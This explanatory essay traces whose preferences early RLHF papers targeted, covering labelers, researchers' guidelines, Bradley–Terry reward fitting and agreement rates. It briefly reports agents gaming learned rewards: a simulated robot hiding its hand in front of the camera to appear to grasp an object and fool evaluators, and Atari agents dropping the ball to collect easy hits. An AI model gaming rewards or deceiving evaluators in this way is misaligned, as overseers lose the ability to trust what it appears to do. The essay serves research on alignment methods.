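# Whose preferences early reinforcement learning from human feedback papers said they were targeting

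## What does a model learn from human feedback, and which people are involved?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action, and the system learns by trial and error to score higher. This works well for video games, which already have a score. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one, and RLHF turns those choices into a score. Developers have applied it to simulated robots, Atari games and, with far greater consequences, language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

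The researchers who built the method between 2017 and 2022, most of them at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, usually called their data "human preferences". They later also called the training "alignment", meaning getting AI systems to act in line with people's intentions or values. Most of the people who supplied the data were contractors, paid to compare outputs following the researchers' written instructions. "Human preferences" could therefore mean the preferences of the contractors, the researchers, the system's eventual users or people in general, and a model that pleases one of these groups may not please another.

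### From comparisons to a trained model

Later work built on the version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A neural network, called the policy, controls an agent in a game or a physics simulation. Software cuts the agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each clip, and the policy is trained to earn higher scores. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and used the reward model in place of human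 feedback for the rest.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Labelers, the people who compare, rank or write outputs for training, first wrote sample answers to prompts for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, and a labeler ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine answers gave the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to learn from. In the last stage, the model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it had started as. No person labelled anything in that stage, so the labelers' preferences could guide it only through the reward model's scores.

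### The Bradley–Terry model

Both teams fitted their reward models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that someone choosing between outputs A and B will choose A:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

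For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the model's score, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other answer. The penalty is small if the preferred answer had a much higher score, and large if it had a lower one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

Suppose that a developer pools 100 labels on one pair of answers, and 70 of them favour A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average penalty is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. (A real reward model shares its parameters among thousands of prompts and will only come near this figure.)

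A 70–30 split in favor of answer A among 100 labels could come from a hundred people who mildly prefer A and would each pick it seven times in ten, or from seventy people who firmly prefer A and thirty who firmly prefer B. One contractor could also have supplied all hundred labels. The fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.85 in every case, because the reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged.

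Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context". They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of them well off. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the richer students a little but deprives the poorer ones of advice they need to work out how to pay for college. The paper also proves that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, a reward model fitted to pooled feedback ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, answers are ranked here by their average chance of beating a rival, and the people who gave the labels are in effect the voters.

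A group of labelers can have majority preferences that don't form a consistent ranking. If three labelers rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this pattern to show that no single scoring of the answers can fit such data. To match each two-thirds majority, the preferred answer must score ln 2 higher than the other, but the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, although none of the labelers ranked them as equal.

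Training the policy can then enlarge a majority's advantage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that, in the ideal outcome, the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, then at β = 1 the trained model gives A 70% of the time, just as the labels did. At β = 5 it gives A about 69 times as often as B, so the thirty dissenting labels have almost no effect on the answers people see. Some developers discard the dissent earlier, by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair.

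Halpern and colleagues say this treatment of dissent assumes that labelers are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a common truth. Christiano and colleagues built a mild form of this assumption into their fitting procedure. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make some errors however obvious the right choice is. With that allowance, the same 70% of labels implies a gap of about 0.96 instead of 0.85, since some of the thirty votes for B now count as errors. Treating disagreement as noise is sensible when labelers judge which clip shows a robot moving faster, but much harder to defend when they judge which of two answers about a political dispute is better.

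The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give the probability that "a judge" prefers one item to another. The formula doesn't depend on who the judge is, so it applies equally to six contractors and a random sample of humanity. Any claim that a reward model captures *human* preferences therefore has to rest on facts about who was hired, what instructions they were given and which prompts were used.

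### Who can influence what

Five groups have a stake in the result, and they differ greatly in what they can influence. The list is close to the one Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT.

| Role | Who they are | What they can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | A person, usually a paid contractor, who compares, ranks or writes outputs | The labels |
| Researcher | The authors and their colleagues, who define the task and check the labels | The guidelines, the screening of labelers, the selection of prompts |
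| Customer | A person or firm using the developer's model through its interface | The prompts, if the developer trains on them |
| End user | A person using a product that a customer has built on the model | Some prompts, indirectly |
| Affected public | People whom the outputs affect although they never use the model | Nothing |

Labelers have less influence on what a model learns than it may seem, because researchers write the guidelines that tell them what to count as better. By changing the guidelines, researchers can get different labels from the same people with the same tastes. For example, a labeler who enjoys detail will still choose the shorter of two accurate answers if the guidelines say to prefer it.

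Researchers also decide which raters to hire and keep. This is often quality control, but it can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two existing sets of human ratings and removed the raters whose answers were least consistent. The majority's judgment of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing raters for their agreement with the researchers, rather than their consistency, would select on opinion directly.

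Customers influence training differently, through prompts that determine which tasks the model is trained on but not which answers are preferred. If a firm submits thousands of requests for advertising copy, the model is trained more on advertising, but a labeler who has never dealt with the firm decides which copy is good. End users have influence only if their words pass through a customer's product into data that the developer keeps. People defamed by generated text have no part in the process.

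### The stated target and the operative target

A paper's stated target is the people whose preferences the paper says the model learns to satisfy. Its operative target is the people whose judgments the procedure actually rewards, given its labels, guidelines, screening and prompts. For the company with the admissions chatbot, the operative target is the better-off majority of the customers who answered, even if the company sincerely says that it trains on what students want.

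The operative target may be someone other than the labelers, even though they produce every label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles labelers might have. They might extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of a wider public. Each role calls for a different procedure. A developer who tests labelers against the researchers' answers and drops those whose answers differ is using them to extend the researchers' judgment, so the operative target is largely the researchers. A developer who wanted labelers to represent the public would pick them at random and expect them to disagree.

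Coyne calls a mismatch between the public description and the actual procedure "misattribution". This is a worry partly because a company that credits its model's behaviour to independent judges, while controlling how they judge, can seem to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

In practice, the target is usually a mixture of the preferences set out in the guidelines and the labelers' own, in proportions that are hard to measure. Labelers rely on their own taste in cases the guidelines do not settle. Papers often report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. A high rate between labelers and researchers could mean that they had the same tastes to begin with, or that the labelers learned to set their own tastes aside.

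### What the model is aligned to, and whose it is

Naming the people still leaves open what about them a model should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible answers and finds a fault in each.

An AI could follow a person's instructions literally, but King Midas got exactly what he asked for and it ruined him. It could follow the intentions behind the instructions, though people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things. It could serve revealed preferences, which are those a person's behaviour shows. But many different preferences can explain the same behaviour, and people choose things that hurt them, wish to control how others live, or have learned from a life of deprivation to want very little. It could also serve ideal preferences, which Gabriel also calls informed preferences. These are the preferences the person would have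 if rational and fully informed. They would not contain mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to harm someone.

The fifth candidate is the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, security and education. But stealing can be in a person's interest, and different people's interests conflict. The last candidate is values, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Gabriel prefers this answer because moral principles can leave room for people's directions while setting limits on them. But it is difficult to decide what the principles are and who has the right to choose them.

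The second difficulty comes up late because most of the discussion concerns one person and one AI, where there is no doubt whose intentions or interests are at issue. Alignment research had also tended to concentrate on a single human operator, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, puts how well a system's objective captures the goal and whose goal it is on separate axes, and argues that progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. For example, if a developer replaced its contractors' quick choices with careful, well-informed ones, the model would still learn the preferences of the same contractors. If the developer instead recruited a representative sample of the world's adults, it could still be collecting quick choices.

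A label in RLHF most resembles a revealed preference, since it records a choice. But the resemblance is loose, because the labeler chooses for pay, under guidelines, and often about a request that somebody else wrote. The recorded preference may therefore be a contractor's guess at what a customer intended, based on a standard that a researcher wrote. Ghafouri and colleagues add that on unfamiliar or morally loaded questions, people may form a preference on the spot or answer without having one.

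## Whose preferences did the first deep-learning papers of 2017 and 2018 mean?

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play old video games and control simulated robots, and nobody outside the project depended on the results. They still used several expressions for the people whose preferences mattered, and these do not all refer to the same people. The table is based on the preprint, which is slightly longer than the conference version.

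| Expression | Where it occurs | How the authors use it |
|---|---|---|
| "our preferences", "our values" | Introduction | To explain why hand-written reward functions are risky |
| "non-expert users" | Introduction, in a list of four requirements | To require that people without technical training can teach the agent |
| "the human", "human overseer" | Method | To name the one person whose choices the mathematics describes |
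| "contractors", "human rater" | Experiments | To report who gave most of the feedback |
| "complex human values" | Last sentence of the conclusion | To state a long-term hope |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) never explains who "we" are. One of its examples is a robot that scrambles an egg. If a programmer gives the robot a simple reward function, it might score well "without actually satisfying our preferences", and here "our" could just mean the programmer's. The next sentence mentions concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", where RL is reinforcement learning. It cites writers on the dangers of advanced AI, so "our" now seems to mean people in general.

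The method section needs only one person. The authors call a human's preferences "generated by" a reward function r if

the human prefers clip A to clip B whenever Σ r(o, a) over A > Σ r(o, a) over B,

where o is what the agent observes at each step and a is the action it takes. If such an r exists, a good agent is one that earns a lot of it. The definition has no place for a second person who disagrees. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, no r can generate both sets of preferences unless it scores the two clips equally.

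### The contractors and their guidelines

Contractors compared the clips for most of the benchmark tasks. They read a short description of each task and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, taking three to five seconds on each. The authors estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. One of the authors gave the feedback on two of the eight robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

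The authors printed the guidelines in an appendix. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and the authors defined "better" separately for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was that its centre moved to the right. Moving left was worse than not moving at all, and if the two clips were about equal, the contractor chose the one with the higher centre. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. The researchers told contractors to prefer a clip in which the dots stayed a middling distance apart throughout to one in which they were close for part of the time and far apart for the rest. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

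These instructions left contractors little room for their own taste, and different instructions could reverse a label. The racing game Enduro had two entries. In the normal game, contractors were to favour passing as many cars as possible, while in "even mode" they were to favour staying level with the other cars and to mark down overtaking. A contractor comparing a clip of a car racing past its rivals with a clip of a car keeping pace should therefore choose the first for the normal game and the second for even mode.

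### A goal fixed in advance

Christiano and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own reward function, which they hid from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because ending them would have given the agent a hint. For comparison, they trained some agents on labels from a "synthetic oracle", a program that always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward. They trained others by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward visible.

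On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agent close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic label and equally useful. Training on the seven Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons per game, with mixed results. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and in Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

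Because the hidden score measures success, it makes no difference whose preferences the labels express. The aim of Pong was set decades before contractors judged clips of it. If two contractors disagree about a pair of clips, the hidden score determines which of them is right. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists "inconsistency between different contractors" alongside plain error as a possible cause of the weaker Atari results. The ideal contractor would reproduce the score exactly, as the oracle did without having any preferences. This was a sensible way to test whether comparisons can convey a goal to an agent, which was the paper's technical question, but it couldn't show what the method does when people want different things.

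The standard robotics rewards include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed this penalty on the grounds that viewers can't see torque in a video, so rewards that include it are poor representatives of "human preferences over trajectories". The owner of a real robot, who pays for electricity and worn-out joints, might care about torque a great deal. "Human preferences" here meant the preferences a viewer could form from a clip of one or two seconds.

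Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot. The guidelines made standing upright the first priority and used speed to the right only to break ties. The benchmark's reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. The researchers attribute the result to asking people to prefer upright robots. The advantage therefore came from a rule that the researchers wrote and the contractors applied, rather than from the contractors' own judgment. Enduro is a better example of the contractors' own contribution. They tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which the guidelines did not spell out, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the actual score.

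Earlier researchers had also judged human feedback against a known score. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action it predicts will get the most approval. Knox and Stone called the person a "human trainer" and wrote that the optimal behaviour is "defined solely by the trainer". In their experiments, however, they told the trainers to aim for the highest benchmark score. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb a hill. In an email to the AI students and postdocs among the Tetris trainers, Knox and Stone asked them to train the agent "to your preference", then offered vodka or a dinner to the person whose agent scored highest. They warned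 the people training the car that just reaching the goal was "not good enough".

Knox and Stone explained that measuring an agent directly against the trainer's own standard is "impractical to impossible". That is a fair reason to use a score, and the 2017 authors could have given it too. But each TAMER agent had a single trainer, so it was at least clear whose feedback had shaped it.

Even earlier, Isbell and Shelton (2001) ran a software agent called Cobot in the online community LambdaMOO. Over five months, 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times, and it learned the preferences of a number of them. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, stored only the two clips and the choice for each comparison, not who made it. They fitted one reward function to all of a task's labels, even when several contractors had worked on the same run.

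### Who taught the robot to backflip?

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used benchmark tasks as a test bed, but it says the method's real purpose was to handle tasks that have no reward function. The researchers trained three such behaviours. Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers had no score to check these behaviours against, so they published videos.

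They also stated, in a single sentence, that the feedback for all three behaviours came "from the authors". The authors had chosen the goals as well. If "our preferences" means the preferences of the people who wrote the paper, then the stated and operative targets are the same here, which makes the backflip the paper's clearest case of an agent trained on what its judges wanted. (The contractor guidelines also contain the entry for Enduro's even mode, which is one of these three behaviours. The authors do not explain why contractors would have needed it.)

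Other accounts of the backflip were less exact. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback "from a non-expert" was sometimes enough, and they included the backflip among the things it could teach. Further down they wrote that "we taught agents various novel behaviours", which is closer to the paper's account. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) credited an unnamed "human evaluator". The conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues is also inexact. Its introduction states that feedback from "a non-expert human" is enough to teach a backflip, but a later section attributes that feedback to the authors. In the preprint, the sentence about non-experts covers only the benchmark tasks.

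The contractors were "unfamiliar with the environments and with our algorithm", which is what most readers would take "non-expert" to mean. The authors had designed the algorithm, and OpenAI reported that the team had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand. They might still count as non-experts in backflips, since they may have had no special knowledge of them and recognising one takes no training. A contractor could probably have taught the backflip too, since contractors had taught the same robot to hop to the right, but the paper has no experiment in which one did.

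The announcements also described the target as humans in general, although only a few people had judged the video clips. OpenAI said the algorithm could "infer what humans want", while the paper's method section refers to "the human". Leike and colleagues ended with the hope of AI that works "with and for all of humanity".

OpenAI, however, was plainer than the paper about the method's limits. It wrote in its announcement that performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". It described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators, so the method rewarded behavior they didn't want until the team added visual cues for depth.

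### When a labeler's preference counts as an error

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues described the target more precisely. They assumed "a human in the loop who has an intention for the agent's task". This person first plays the game for the agent to imitate, then compares clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent's goal is to match the person's intended behaviour as closely as possible.

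In practice, several parties shared this role. An expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, and contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning gave the human labels. In most of the experiments, a program replaced the human judge and gave up to 6,800 labels per run, based only on the Atari score.

Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in three of the nine games: Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues considered four possible causes of poor performance. The reward model might fit the labels badly, the agent might fail to maximise the learned reward, or the contractors might make mistakes, which they did in 5% to 10% of labels. The fourth was "a misalignment between the true (Atari) reward function and the human's reward function". In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, the human labels penalised deaths, which the game's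 score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labels rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

By the paper's own definition, an agent that avoids dying because its human judge dislikes deaths is doing something right. The paper counts this as a failure because it treats the Atari score as the true reward. That choice is defensible, since hardly anyone wants a player that stays out of danger by doing very little. The contractors were probably trying to encourage good play, and their labels misrepresented their own wishes as well as the score.

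The contractors' dislike of deaths may have come from their instructions. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that they instructed contractors as in the 2017 paper, to judge only what the clips showed. The Atari guidelines that Christiano and colleagues printed called a visible death "definitely bad", and their entry for Breakout began with hitting the ball. If the contractors of 2018 read the same text, they punished deaths because researchers told them to, and other researchers then classed the result as a difference between human preferences and the true goal.

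### One agent and one user

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), turned the approach into a long-term research programme with a single target, the user. It defines the "agent alignment problem" as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" Christiano and colleagues had at one point called the person comparing clips "the user" in their 2017 paper, but the 2018 paper made the word part of the definition.

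In this scheme the user gives the feedback, judges the results and decides how far to trust the agent. The scheme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. Some results are still hard to judge unaided. A user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, would have to read the whole book before giving any feedback. In the proposed solution, called recursive reward modeling, the user first trains simpler agents to help with tasks such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar. With each round the user does a smaller share of the judging and relies more on other agents, but the aim is still to satisfy the user's intentions.

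Leike and colleagues use the term "preference payload" for the questions the definition leaves out: whose preferences the agent should be aligned to, how a developer should combine the preferences of different users, and when the agent should disobey. They put these questions outside the paper's scope "despite their obvious importance" and limit themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user". The 2017 paper contains no such statement, although its mathematics has the same restriction.

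They also describe their approach as "agnostic" about ethics, law and what the user prefers, provided there is enough feedback. This is plausible for one user, since the procedure is the same whatever the user wants, but much less plausible for several, because someone has to decide how to combine their feedback. Pooling all the labels is already a decision, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it in effect settles disagreements by Borda count. A developer who trains on several people's labels has therefore answered part of the payload question, perhaps without noticing.

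The experiments behind the programme did not have a user in the paper's sense either. To show how well a learned reward can match a task, Leike and colleagues reproduced plots for nine Atari games from Ibarz and colleagues and described the rewards as "learned from user preferences". But the labels came from paid contractors and from the program that read the score. The contractors had no purpose of their own for an agent that plays Breakout and were applying somebody else's idea of good play. Calling them users did little harm as long as the game kept score.

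## Why did the summarization papers make the researchers' judgment the standard?

In the Atari experiments, the game's score showed which of two contractors was right. Summaries have no score, and researchers at OpenAI had nothing comparable when they took the method from games to text in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned that their comparisons had no "unambiguous ground truth". They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

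Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labels. Its labelers picked the best of four outputs. The researchers explained the task to Scale through written guidelines and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. The guidelines for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. Under them, a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Labelers had to learn the rest from the researchers' comparisons.

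Scale ran most of the quality control. It taught each task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then hid these questions among the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. It only sometimes also checked labels against the researchers' own, so freelancers stayed on the project mainly by agreeing with other labelers.

The researchers' guidelines could still strongly affect the model. For the happy-tone task, the researchers told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. During one training run, a programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep at the time, and wrote afterwards that letting any labeler halt training could have prevented this.

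### A model that learned to copy

The two style tasks went well with only 5,000 comparisons each. Summarising took 60,000, and the trained model oddly copied most of its sentences whole from the source, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. When three labelers compared the model's summary with a reference summary written by a person, the majority chose the model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred a summary that simply copied the first three sentences, which beat the trained model's on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

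Ziegler and colleagues called it "worrisome" that their model won 96% of comparisons, a result that would have been a success if the aim had been to satisfy the labelers. They blamed a "mismatch" between the quality they had hoped to teach the model and what the labelers had judged. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), said more bluntly that the researchers had matched the labelers' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own". The researchers had read the reference summaries themselves and found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They attributed the difference to labelers wanting to work fast, since it is much quicker to see that a summary copies the post than to judge whether it conveys the point.

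### How far apart were the researchers and the labelers?

After collecting the data for the 2019 paper, two of its authors answered 100 questions that five labelers had each already answered. The main text reports that the two authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four outputs. It also reports that they agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on the happy-tone task and 46% on Reddit summaries, but an appendix gives these figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with one another.

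| Who is compared (appendix figures) | Happy tone | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The main text probably took its figures from the wrong row. The paper's overall conclusion still holds, because in both versions labelers agreed with the authors far less than the authors agreed with each other. But the correction affects how to explain the disagreement. If the labelers had been applying the authors' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with the authors more often than with other labelers, because two careless people differ more than a careless person and a careful one. The happy-tone figures fit that explanation (44% agreement with the authors against 38% with other labelers). On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed more often with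 each other than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own.

This is weak evidence, since the gap between 38% and 46% is not large compared with the margins of error. The figures also cover only outputs of the original model, which copied much less than the trained one, so they can't show how sharply the two groups differed about copying.

### Was it a labeling failure or a discovery?

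When labelers favored summaries made of copied sentences, Ziegler and colleagues treated the result as a problem of data quality rather than as evidence that people prefer such summaries. This was defensible, because a labeler who picks the copied summary to finish sooner isn't expressing a taste for copied summaries, and might well choose the other one when reading Reddit at home. On this view, the labels misrepresented even the labelers' own preferences.

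However, the researchers inferred the shortcut from the results and offered no timing data or labeler interviews to confirm it. They had also helped create the conditions for it. Their system kept retraining on fresh judgments, so it needed labels back within about 30 minutes, which made it hard to catch careless work before the model learned from it.

Labelers who cared about accuracy also had good reason to prefer copied sentences. Their guidelines penalised information that wasn't in the source and did not mention copying. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and only 8 from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. The second model often swapped people's names or ran separate sentences together. Ziegler and colleagues accepted that accuracy was a reason to prefer copying, but pointed out that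 it doesn't explain why labelers also rejected summaries written by people.

Part of the explanation came a year later, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on news articles with labelers they had trained themselves, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). These labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers examined 143 of the judgments and looked closely at the 20 in which labelers had most strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. This was probably because news sites had written the summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers generally agreed with the labelers' ratings.

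Those 20 were the worst cases for the reference summaries, so they don't show what a typical one is like. They do show that, for news, some of what OpenAI attributed to haste in 2019 was sound judgment about flawed references. For Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with the second project's trained labelers, which supports OpenAI's original explanation.

The copying result therefore reflected a mixture of shortcuts, gaps in the guidelines and defensible preferences. To call it a failure, the researchers needed a standard other than the labels, and their only one was their own opinion of the summaries. In 2019 they routinely judged their models' outputs themselves, because they knew they would do the task honestly, but they felt "epistemically uneasy" about reporting the numbers and published only the accuracy counts.

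### Labelers hired to stand in for the researchers

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues no longer expressed this unease. They defined their task as producing Reddit summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired labelers because they had limited capacity to do the comparisons themselves. This nearly defines the role Coyne calls extension, in which designers have no reason to defer to an annotator they think is wrong.

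The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, then drafted guidelines. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they then hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They paid the contractors by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. Instead of retraining constantly, as in 2019, they collected labels in large batches so that they had time to check them.

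New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. OpenAI later used a different form of this test for InstructGPT. In the main work, a labeler first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better.

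The researchers kept monitoring the labelers throughout the project and fired the lowest performers. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they differed. Labelers asked questions and discussed hard cases in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours, and sometimes video calls with individual labelers to go over disagreements.

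The researchers also used their own judgments to choose between reward models. For each labeler, they worked out how confident a label had to be for them to expect to agree with it 80% of the time, and they tested candidate reward models only on labels above that level. They still trained on the less confident labels, because leaving them out made the reward model worse.

The new guidelines listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labelers were to learn how to trade them off "through practice and feedback". One pair of summaries shows why the order mattered. A woman whose mother had left when she was fourteen wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. Summary B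 said only that she expected to turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate because she had never said she had doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but not a fair picture of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The guidelines rank essence above accuracy, so they favor A. A developer who put accuracy first would have trained the model towards B, and could have used the same seven labelers.

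### What does 77% agreement show?

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 ± 2% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 ± 4% (± one standard error). These rates come from the set of comparisons that the researchers had labeled most heavily, between pairs of summaries from one of the models trained only by imitation, and they exclude pairs that either person called equal. Across the whole training set, the researchers estimated that they agreed with labelers 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

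It may seem strange that labelers could match the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. The likeliest explanation is chance, since the difference of 4 points is smaller than its own standard error of about 4.5. But it could also be real. Suppose that each pair has an answer the researchers would settle on as a group, and that individuals miss it at random. Two researchers who each find this answer 84% of the time will agree on

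0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73%

of pairs. A labeler who finds it 90% of the time will agree with one of them on

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 ≈ 77%.

On these assumptions, the labelers followed the researchers' collective standard more closely than the individual researchers did. This is quite possible, because labelers did the task all day and most researchers did it only occasionally.

Labelers agreed with researchers much more than they had in 2019. The raw rates are hard to compare, because the earlier labelers chose among four outputs and the later ones between two. A rough correction subtracts the agreement rate expected from random choice and divides by the largest possible gain over that rate, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this measure, agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Agreement among researchers barely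 changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, so the improvement came from finding or training labelers who judged as the researchers did.

If OpenAI wanted a model that summarises the way its researchers would, the 77% agreement rate shows that the labels were about as good as the researchers' own. They were also far cheaper to collect in quantity.

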